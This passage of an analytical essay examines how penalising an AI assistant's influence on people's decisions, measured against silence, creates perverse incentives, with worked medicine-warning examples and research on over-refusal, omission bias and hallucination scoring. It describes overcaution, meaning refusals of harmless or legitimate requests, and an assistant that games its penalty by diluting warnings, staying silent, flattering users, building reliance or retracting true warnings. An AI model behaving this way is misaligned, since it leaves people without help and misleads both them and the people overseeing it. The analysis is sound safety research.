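The clear warning has b = 16.7, so the assistant gives it in full until λ reaches about 14. At λ = 20 the best influence is 0.42, and at λ = 50 it is 0.17, so only 37% of people phone. Under a squared penalty, the best influence shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so the assistant weakens its answers instead of staying silent.

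The assistant can dilute its warnings without weakening their wording. If the designer squares the average influence over all users, the assistant can reach 0.42 by warning 69% of people clearly and saying nothing to the rest. Someone reading the transcripts would find excellent warnings in some conversations and no mention of the subject in others.

Another option is to penalize only the part of influence above a limit. If the limit is 0.10, the vague remark always scores 2, and the clear warning scores 10 − 0.50λ. The assistant then never stays silent, but it gives the vague remark whenever λ is above 16, so people get replies just within the limit.

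### Telling people what they already believe

The assistant could also tell people that what they already planned to do sounds sensible. It tells those who meant to take both medicines that this is common, and those who meant to phone that it is wise to check. If nobody's plan changes, 20% still phone and the influence is 0. Suppose users enjoy the agreement and rate it +1.

This reassurance scores 1 at every λ, so it always beats silence. It also beats the clear warning, which scores 10 − 0.60λ, when λ is above 15. The vague remark no longer scores highest at any λ, because by the time it overtakes the clear warning, both score less than 1. Above λ = 15, the penalty therefore favors telling people what they already believe.

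Squaring the influence only delays this, because the best diluted warning scores b²/(4λ), which drops below 1 when λ passes about 69. Penalizing silence makes no difference, because the assistant is talking.

In practice, reassurance may have some influence on people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares people who consulted a moderately sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user, with a control group. The chatbot made people's choices less polarised, even though sycophancy should push people further in the direction they already lean. On tasks with a correct answer, chatbot users' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than the control group's. The paper hypothesises that the chatbot also supplied useful information and raised points that people would otherwise have neglected.

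That chatbot had no influence penalty. If the hypothesis is right, the useful information changed people's choices, so a penalty would have discouraged the information but not the agreement. People also became more certain of their answers after using the chatbot. A record of their decisions would not show this, even though someone who feels surer about taking two medicines may pay less attention to the leaflet.

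When most people would make a bad choice by default, a penalty for departing from silence can be smaller for a false all-clear than for the truth. An all-clear that cuts phoning from 20% to 5% incurs a quarter of the penalty for the clear warning, because most people were already going to skip the call. Krakovna and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a car on a winding road will crash if its driving system does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a penalty measured from inaction doesn't count a spill against the system.

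### Influence at no measured cost

A system whose reward depends on what people decide can benefit from staying silent. Suppose a company selling medicines runs the assistant and gives it 10 points for each person who takes both medicines without phoning. With first-time users, silence earns an average of 8 points per person. Falsely telling them there is no need to phone earns 9.5 − 0.15λ, which is more than silence earns only when λ is below 10.

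If users have come to rely on the assistant's warnings and only 5% of them phone when it stays silent, the assistant earns 9.5 points per person by staying silent. The penalty on silence is 0 at every λ, so a large enough λ stops the assistant from lying, but no λ stops it from staying silent, which leads users to the same decisions as the lie.

Reliance also increases the penalty on warnings. For these users, a clear warning raises phoning from 5% to 80%, an influence of 0.75. If its benefit is still 10, it scores below silence once λ exceeds 13.3, compared with 16.7 for first-time users. For cautious people, 70% of whom would phone anyway, the warning has an influence of only 0.10, and the threshold is λ = 100. When benefit comes from ratings, the penalty therefore removes warnings first for the people whose decisions they would change most. If benefit were instead proportional to the number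 of extra calls, the threshold would be the same for everyone.

A system can also create the reliance that makes its silence effective. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk to a person. The person follows the advice in a fraction ε of rounds and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, this fraction becomes

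new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η measures how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ measures how fast reliance fades. In each round, the adviser chooses between the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, and a slightly less helpful one that builds some. It then earns the person's approval, which is higher if the person already relies on it.

In Oberman's numerical example, reliance does not fade, and a message that builds it loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval. The message raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, so it takes 15 later rounds to make up the loss. For an adviser with the same goal throughout, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of up to 15 rounds, which leave at most 14 later ones, but does in sessions of 16.

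Oberman points out that a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Its measured influence is then zero, so no limit on individual messages will catch it, however strict. The model covers only people who follow advice, not those who draw their own conclusions from it, so it does not deal with silence directly. But the same thing could happen with the medicines. If an assistant spends a month telling people that their safe combinations are fine, when they had no intention of phoning, its measured influence that month is zero, but afterwards fewer of them phone when it says nothing.

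### Undoing one's own help

A penalty can also reward a system for undoing the good it has done, as when the robot rescues the vase from the conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the robot earned 50 points for the rescue and had 20 steps, which gave it plenty of time to put the vase back.

Whether the robot put the vase back on the belt depended partly on how the penalty measured change. Some versions counted only losses that the robot could never reverse. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so these versions did not penalize the rescue, and the robot had no penalty to cancel. When the penalty counted change in either direction and the baseline was inaction from the start, the robot always put the vase back. The measure of an AI's influence also counts change in either direction, so it belongs with the versions that failed.

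A system can do the same thing in conversation. Suppose that λ is 10, that the user rates the clear warning as soon as it arrives, and that the penalty applies to the final decision. The warning alone scores 10 − 6 = 4. If the assistant then adds that the risk is small, and the share of users who phone drops from 80% to 50%, the score rises to 7. If it takes the warning back completely, so that only 20% phone, the score rises to 10. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to give an excellent warning, collect the rating and then talk the user out of phoning.

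Comparing each message with silence at that moment removes this incentive. The warning loses 6 points and the softening remark another 3, so the total falls to 1. But the same rule penalises honest corrections. If the assistant has raised a false alarm about two safe medicines, correcting it lowers the chance that the user phones from 80% back to 20% and loses another 6 points, so the assistant scores higher by leaving its mistake uncorrected.

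Lindner and colleagues therefore distinguish good offsetting from bad. The shopping robot should close the front door behind it, because opening the door was only a means to its task. Putting the vase back is bad, because the purpose of the task was to keep the vase unbroken. They conclude that existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or prevent both, and that the field needs a new baseline.

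Lindner and colleagues discuss a remedy that uses inaction from the start as the baseline and gives the reward for as long as the task stays done. The robot would earn points while the vase is intact, and the assistant would earn them only if the person still had the warning in mind when deciding. They object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also lead the system to ignore the result's harmful side effects. Many tasks also have no clear finished state, and a system that keeps earning points after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last two objections seem weaker for a single question about medicines, because the task ends when the person decides.

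The table shows how each baseline treats these kinds of behaviour. It assumes that the penalty applies to people's final decisions, except when the baseline is silence at the last step.

| What the assistant does | Baseline: no AI at all | Baseline: silence throughout | Baseline: silence at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent with people whom advertising has led to expect warnings | Costs points | Free | Free |
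| Builds trust in earlier conversations, then stays silent | Costs points | Costs points | Free |
| Takes back a true warning | Saves points | Saves points | Costs points |
| Corrects its own false alarm | Saves points | Saves points | Costs points |

The entry for building trust, measured against a baseline of silence throughout, depends on when the comparison starts. If the designer restarts it with every conversation, trust from earlier conversations becomes part of the baseline, and the later silence again carries no penalty.

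Using the person's original plan as the baseline has a different fault, the one that made the robot take the sushi off the belt. If a leaflet persuades someone to phone, the assistant loses points for the change of plan even though it said nothing. It can win them back by telling the person to ignore the leaflet. It can also save points by taking back its own warning, since that returns the person to the original plan. In the vase example, the robot could not save points by undoing its own action when the baseline was the starting state, because a vase put back on the belt breaks and cannot return to how it was.

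### Forbidding influence altogether

As λ grows without limit, the penalty becomes a ban. Carroll and colleagues analyse such a ban in their model of people whose wants can change. The system may consider only policies under which people's wants develop exactly as they would under inaction, and it must choose the one that people rate most highly as they go along. In most of the examples, inaction was the only optimal policy.

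For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The ban prevents the nudge, so she doesn't exercise. It also stops an AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, as most people would want.

Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples the same mathematical structure. In both, a person has two possible sets of wants, an action switches the person from one set to the other, and each action has the same ratings. A rule that uses only this structure must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, the rule will get at least one of them wrong. No choice of λ can fix this, because the model leaves out the information that distinguishes the two cases.

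They also propose a gentler test, unambiguous desirability, which permits a policy to influence a person as long as every version of the person that the system could bring about rates that policy at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

Inaction always passes the test, and sometimes it is the only option that does. Bob judges the conspiracy theories differently before and after his conversion, and Diana judges the nudge differently when she is tired and when she is energised, so only inaction passes in both cases. Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies for five examples, and the test led the AI to depart from inaction in just one. In that example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he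 aims for. The AI makes him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The researchers marked this result as hard to assess.

The ban forbids the medicine warning because it changes what people do, but allows reassurance that leaves every plan as it was. This gentler test allows the warning if people would want it both before and after hearing it, as most people about to take a dangerous combination presumably would. Advice on politics or religion is less likely to pass, because whether people welcome such persuasion often depends on whether it has already changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable for an AI that would draw people into conspiracy theories, but too strict for an AI personal trainer.

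### Whether a small penalty avoids the problem

A defender of the penalty can reply that all these faults come from setting λ too high. In the first example, the clear warning scores highest at every λ below 16, or below 15 if reassurance is also available. A designer could set λ to 5 and get clear warnings.

But the designer added the penalty to restrain harmful influence, and a small λ may not do that. Suppose the assistant can also exaggerate the danger. The exaggerated warning makes 95% of people phone, for an influence of 0.75, and users rate it 12 because they believe they have had a narrow escape. It scores higher than the honest warning when λ is below 13.3. Reassurance wins when λ is above 15, so the honest warning scores highest only between 13.3 and 15.

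Lindner and colleagues explain why a designer can easily miss such a range. Designers often set λ by starting high and lowering it in steps until the system behaves well. With fixed steps, the system can jump from inaction straight to unsafe behaviour. In this example, a designer who starts at 20 and goes down by 4 gets reassurance at 20 and 16, then exaggeration at 12. Smaller steps would find the range, but the designer would have to recognise an honest warning, and some of the trials could harm people in the meantime.

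Sometimes no suitable range of λ exists. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the total mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces more waste that is harmless. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and changing λ only affects whether the plant runs at all. A penalty on measured influence has the same defect. A true warning about dangerous medicines and a false alarm about safe ones can each raise phoning by 60 points, and if users cannot tell them apart, they may rate both at 10. The two messages then have the same score at every λ.

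A general-purpose assistant also needs one λ for very different questions. If a film recommendation changes 80% of people's choices and has a benefit of 2, it scores lower than silence at λ = 2.5. A penalty too small to stop exaggerated health warnings could still stop the assistant from recommending films. A designer could set λ separately for each subject, but would then have to judge how much influence is acceptable on each, which the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

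This may get worse as systems become more capable. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent able to predict the consequences of its actions in detail will predict that almost everything it does changes the world, so nearly every action carries a large penalty. An assistant that could predict people well would predict that even a remark about the weather affects what they do that afternoon.

### Whether a narrow target avoids it

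The penalty could apply only to decisions that the designer wants the assistant to leave alone. If it covers influence on how people vote but not on whether they phone a pharmacist, the warning about medicines incurs no penalty and scores highest at every λ. This is a stronger reply than lowering λ, and experiments on a related kind of penalty support it.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models to do system-administration and customer-service tasks while following rules, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. When rewarded only for finishing the task, the models broke the rules in nearly every attempt. When the researchers also penalized each violation, violations fell almost to zero and the models still finished most tasks.

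On a benchmark of real computer commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The drop in harm therefore did not come from the model doing less. The model in this test was small and rarely completed a task with or without the penalty, so the result shows little about how the penalty affects success.

When Li and Shi removed the reward for finishing and kept only a penalty, success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the inaction trap. They also found that the penalty did not work reliably without points for following the rules and a few scripted examples of doing so. They advise penalising specific bad actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because a system can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

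These conditions hold for some kinds of influence. In the experiments, a model could finish the task with or without breaking the rules. An assistant can likewise explain how to register to vote without changing whom anyone votes for. But when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, a useful answer helps by changing what they do. Penalizing influence on that decision therefore penalizes the help itself, however narrowly the designer defines the penalty.

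A designer might keep the penalty on such decisions but apply it only to changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes this approach with software agents. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, partly so that inaction is not penalised, and penalises only negative effects. For the medicines, the penalty would then apply to a false all-clear but not to a true warning. The designer must know which changes are for the worse, which is manageable for dangerous drug combinations but much harder for careers or marriages. The penalty would still not apply to silence that leaves a reliant user in danger.

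A narrow target also leaves other decisions unprotected. If the penalty covers only whether people phone a pharmacist, an assistant can get people who would have phoned nobody to ask it more questions, and its measured influence stays at 0. Silence also still scores zero on the decision the penalty does cover. An assistant penalised for influencing votes could answer questions about one candidate's scandals and say nothing about the other's. If readers expect it to mention any scandal it knows of, its silence favours the second candidate but goes unpenalised.

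## Whether trained language models show the same pattern

No developer appears to have trained a deployed assistant on a literal penalty for departing from silence, so the evidence from real chatbots is by analogy. Developers do train assistants to avoid harmful output, and the simplest version of that training does not penalize refusals. Under that training, as under the influence penalty, the system can always avoid a bad score by withholding its help.

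Over-refusal in chatbots is only loosely analogous to silence under an influence penalty. An influence penalty applies to a true warning as much as to a lie, whereas harmlessness training penalises only text that a judge considers harmful. A refusal also isn't silence, since people react to it. Over-refusal can therefore show that models drift towards whatever their training doesn't penalise, but it is weak evidence of how strongly a real influence penalty would push them.

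### How training makes refusal free

In this training, a developer collects requests, many of them meant to provoke harmful replies, and the assistant writes two or more replies to each. People, or another model, judge which reply is less harmful. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how the judges would score any reply. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

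If the judges look only at harm, a refusal will rarely lose, because it contains almost nothing to object to, and a good answer can at best tie with it. Developers therefore mix in other comparisons that reward helpfulness, and the assistant learns to answer ordinary requests. But it can still learn to refuse requests that look a little like the dangerous ones. Suppose a good answer earns 1 point, a harmful one loses 19, and a refusal scores 0. If the assistant estimates a 90% chance that its answer about two medicines is harmless, the expected score for answering is 0.90 − 1.90 = −1, so refusing scores better. Answering has the higher expected score only if that chance is above 95%.

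Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw this pattern early. In the harmlessness training its researchers described in 2022, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model and marked the more harmful of two replies. An evasive reply was seldom the more harmful one. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* reported that the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to the crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies.

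"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness judgements with those of a model following written principles. It aimed for a "non-evasive" assistant, meaning one that engages with a harmful request by explaining its objections. Crowdworkers comparing the assistants were told to prefer a thoughtful harmless reply to an evasive one, so evasion counted against an assistant when the other reply was better. This instruction doesn't address whether a model should have answered a borderline question in full. An assistant can be non-evasive and still fail to help someone who only wanted to know about cough medicine, if it explains its objections at length instead of answering.

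### Over-refusal, then and now

Researchers later built tests to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes the two best known. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are safe. The OR-Bench paper reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 models, so models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones.

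The correlation of 0.89 suggests that the models differed mainly in how readily they refused. If they had differed mainly in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the better models would have refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, and the correlation would have been low or negative. The result is what one would expect if each developer had penalized harm to a different degree but given refusals a similarly low penalty. However, the models were different companies' products and differed in many other ways.

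Results in 2026 are mixed. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. The two models are of the same class, but only Fable 5 went on general release. The over-refusal that XSTest was built to detect has shrunk a good deal, at least by Anthropic's own tests.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) collects results from outside tests of Fable 5, whose safeguards hand some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw this handoff on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

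Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The gap between two such scores depends entirely on how the tester scores a refusal. Because the older model answered requests that Fable 5 refused, a user's alternative to Fable 5's answer was often a weaker answer rather than silence.

Anthropic says it set a wide safety margin for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, the next version, because the model had become more capable. The company accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. They made fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

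The old trade-off also appears within a single product line. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### What reward models prefer

The reward model determines how much a refusal is penalized in training. Zheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred an evasive answer to any open refusal, also tested the same kinds of reply on five publicly available reward models and on GPT-4o acting as a judge. Each model scored a full answer and four styles of refusal to the same question. The researchers ran the test with no motive given for asking, with a benign motive and with a malicious one.

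The evasive answer often ranked last among the refusal styles, and several reward models ranked the flat refusal highest when the motive was malicious. The nine chatbots the researchers tested rarely gave evasive answers on their own, which is consistent with the evasive answer's low ranking.

Zheng and colleagues regard this mismatch with people's preferences as a fault in the reward models. But many participants seem not to have noticed that the evasive answer withheld anything, so a reward model that gives it a lower score may benefit users.

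The results also limit the analogy with the influence penalty. Under that penalty, vague remarks can score highest over a range of λ, but these reward models pushed towards a full answer or an open refusal. They also did not always favour refusal. For questions that looked harmless, most of them favoured full or vague answers until the researchers supplied a malicious motive, and then favoured flat or explained refusals. Two of them ranked the full answer first even for questions that looked harmful, whatever the motive. The companies behind the leading assistants use their own reward models, which may behave differently.

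### Requests to get round a bad rule

XSTest and OR-Bench count a refusal as a mistake only when the request is harmless. Pattison and colleagues wanted requests that involve breaking a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help. In some, the body that imposed the rule had no right to do so. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. A control group involved fair rules. Automated checks removed cases where a moderate, impartial person might defend the rule, and two human reviewers each passed 98% of a sample of 200.

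The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models gave usable help in 24.6% of cases where the rule was bad and 4.2% where it was fair. They therefore distinguished between the two to some extent, although the paper's title suggests they were blind to the difference.

Some of the requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, which would be a good reason to refuse. Excluding those requests, the models still withheld help in 59.6% of the bad-rule cases. They also distinguished better between good and bad rules in the remaining cases, with a gap of 33 percentage points compared with 9 in the riskier ones. A system would behave roughly this way if the prospect of harm outweighed every other consideration.

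The headline figure needs careful reading because it counts a reply as a failure to help if the person still couldn't do what they had asked for help with, even when the reply offered sympathy, general information or a legal route. Such replies are very different from silence, and some would probably change what a real person did next. Someone with an unfair landlord might benefit more from being referred to a tenants' organisation than from a way round the lease. The model also has only the user's account of what the landlord did.

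According to the model that graded the replies, in more than half of the refusals the assistant discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed and then declined anyway. Human reviewers found that this grader overcounted these discussions, so the true share is probably lower.

Models that were more willing to help did not necessarily show better judgement. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the bad-rule cases, the most of any model, but also in 33.5% of the fair-rule cases. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped in 7.7% to 10.8% of the bad-rule cases. Penalising harm less would move a model from GPT-5.4's behaviour towards Grok 4's, without teaching it which rules are unjust.

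### Advising people to do nothing

A model can also favour inaction in its advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran two preregistered studies of 474 and 491 people. In dilemmas where a moral rule conflicted with the balance of harms and benefits, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on how the question was worded.

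404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the results for people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On questions about a job that a person hates but that helps many others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, changing the question from doing something to not doing it shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

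Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) recounts in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that they compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had gone through chatbot training, and a third, called Centaur, had been trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the two biases strongly. Since Centaur had extra training too, the cause seems to be what chatbot training teaches.

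That is good evidence about where the biases enter, at least for one model family, but it doesn't show that unpenalized refusals cause them. Chatbot training includes many things, and Maier, one of the researchers, blamed the reliance on people's opinions of what a good reply looks like. If those people are uneasy about recommending drastic action, they could produce the same bias even with no refusals in the data.

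Later work complicates the finding. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two forms each. For example, in one form, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to, and the model must say whether to tell him. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone stops him, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, so its answers consistently favor only inaction. Eight models answered "no" to both forms in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. The larger model in each family did so less often, and for Llama 3.1 the rate was 49% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger. The researchers had picked dilemmas likely to bring out the bias, and the average was 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random selection.

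In this design, however, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model biased towards that word would appear biased towards inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a bias in models of an earlier generation, which leaned towards "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities with 1.35 million trials on ten newer models. He varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position in the answer order. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference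 for rejecting things.

Several newer models had the reverse tendency. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning hardly favoured either word, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, however the question was framed. So the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is not a stable trait of trained models. Huang studied how models answer questions, not whether they prefer inaction, so the omission bias may persist in models that no longer favour "no".

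Even a strong omission bias would only partly match the influence penalty. Advising inaction incurs no penalty when people would have done nothing anyway. But if someone has already decided to report a dishonest employer, a chatbot that talks them out of it has a large measured influence.

### When silence scores no better than a mistake

Language models also make the opposite error, answering when they should say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

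Part of their explanation is how models first learn from text. When facts follow no pattern, a model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

Scoring explains the rest. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could still be lower than the score for a passable answer containing invented facts. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will get models that guess.

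They propose telling the model how confident it has to be. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Take a threshold of 75%. A wrong answer then costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's own list gives 2 for this threshold, which seems to be a slip.) A model that is 60% sure two medicines are safe together expects 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 from answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading it would have expected 0.60 and guessed. At 90% confidence it expects 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 and should answer.

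The same arithmetic covers refusals. Let a good answer earn 1, a bad answer lose c, and no answer score s. Answering pays when

p > (s + c) / (1 + c)

The table applies this to several scoring methods. The formula doesn't apply in the fourth row because a good answer earns nothing there, but the comparison is simple without it.

| Scoring | Good answer | Bad answer | No answer | Answering pays when the chance of a good answer is |
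|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |
| Threshold of 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | above 75% |
| Heavy penalty for harm | 1 | −19 | 0 | above 95% |
| Harm only, no credit for help | 0 | −1 | 0 | never |
| Heavy penalty for harm, refusals penalised | 1 | −19 | −3 | above 80% |

Silence scores 0 in the first four rows, but the best policy ranges from always answering to never answering because it depends on how the scores for good and bad answers compare with that 0. The model guesses when silence scores the same as a mistake and refuses when silence scores the same as a good answer. If a developer scores trivia the first way and chemistry the second, the same assistant can guess at trivia questions and refuse chemistry questions.

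Observations of trained models fit this pattern, though none is a controlled test. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question left out something essential, such as whom it was about, only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. By contrast, Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which the largest Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of invented answers among those it attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions were not dangerous, so a model can become too quiet for reasons other than avoiding harm.

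### Other reasons for refusing too much

Models may refuse harmless requests because they react to alarming words, which is compatible with the explanation that training does not penalize such refusals. Without a penalty, a model has no incentive to learn more than this crude cue. XSTest was designed around the idea that models react to alarming words, and the low rates of over-refusal on ordinary prompts in 2026 are what one would expect if better models read more carefully. Pattison and colleagues also cite work showing that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model could refuse a request without judging it harmful.

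Crude reading is a poor explanation of the refusals over unjust rules, since many of those replies discussed what was wrong with the rule. GPT-5.4 also helped in about the same share of bad-rule cases with extra reasoning (9.7%) as without it (9.9%). The rates were nearly the same for the large and small versions of GPT-5.4 too, although these presumably differ in how well they read. This suggests the cause is something the versions share, such as their developer's training data or policy.

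Deliberate policy accounts for some over-refusal. Anthropic chose the wide margin on its cybersecurity classifiers, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A blocked security researcher may disagree with these decisions, but the developers considered the downside of refusing harmless requests and chose to accept it, at least for now, so these refusals aren't an accidental result of scoring. Anthropic's margin is also set in separate classifiers, so the refusals it causes are weak evidence about what the model itself learned.

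Legal caution is harder to assess. A company that fears lawsuits has more to lose from a harmful answer than from an unhelpful refusal, since few people sue over advice they didn't get. Pan and Xu's tests of Chinese models suggest that legal rules can cause refusals, although Pan and Xu could not prove it. The evidence for American companies is weaker. Fear of liability would also need some way to affect the model, most likely a higher penalty for harm or a lower one for refusing. If so, the scores would still explain the refusals, and legal caution may explain why the developer chose those scores.

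To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on the same requests and vary only the score for refusing. If scoring is the main cause, over-refusal should fall steadily as that score is lowered, and harmful answers should rise unless the model also learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Li and Shi ran a similar experiment by removing the reward for finishing a task, but their agents carried out tasks rather than giving advice.

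## Ways to keep a reference point without rewarding silence

Lowering the score for saying nothing could make an overly quiet system speak more, but that alone would not stop it from steering people when it does speak. Several proposals try to solve both problems, and they differ mainly in whether and where they include silence in the calculation.

### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose an alternative to penalising influence. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. The system earns no reward for anything it achieves through the delicate part, but still earns reward for whatever else its actions achieve.

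The calculation takes two simulations. The first runs a default action, such as silence, and records how the person's beliefs develop. The second runs the action under consideration but replaces the person's beliefs at every step with the recorded ones. The reward in the second simulation is the action's score:

score(action) = reward(action, beliefs as they would develop under the default action)

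In a toy example, a robot is heading for a melting ice cream. It earns 1 point by the long path and 10 by the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. With ordinary training, the robot learns to push. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the score is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the robot does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path.

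The same method removes an incentive that no influence penalty could remove. In the earlier example, a company gave its assistant 10 points for each person who took both medicines without phoning, and only 5% of the people who relied on its warnings phoned when it stayed silent. Suppose the designer treats beliefs about the danger as delicate and silence as the default. The score is then calculated as if 5% phone whatever the assistant sends, so a lie, a true warning and silence all earn 9.5 points per person. If the default were a world without the assistant, in which 20% phone, all three would earn 8. The choice of default changes the total but not the ranking. The default would matter if the reward depended on the message and the belief together, as when an advertisement works only on people who already think the medicines are safe.

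If warning and silence earn the same reward, the assistant has no reason to warn anyone, so the designer has to add a reward that does not depend on the person's beliefs. A pharmacist could read each message and award up to 10 points for accuracy. The assistant would then give the clear warning, even though it earns nothing for its influence. But if the designer rewards the assistant only when people phone, the method cancels that reward too, because whether people phone depends on what they believe.

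The method also doesn't prevent side effects, because an assistant with no motive to change a belief may still change it while doing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need to assume what they call stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

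The assumption fails in their own experiment, which simulated a news service whose readers grow more interested in whatever topics they see, and treated the readers' preferences as delicate. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the service recommended articles at random. An accurate service also shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if the service has no incentive to do so.

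Reliance on an assistant's silence is probably unstable in this sense, because accurate warnings teach users to rely on silence even if training never rewarded the assistant for building that reliance. The robot in the toy example has a related weakness. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this a sensible response to changed circumstances. By the same logic, an assistant that would never mislead a user could still benefit from a mistake the user had already made.

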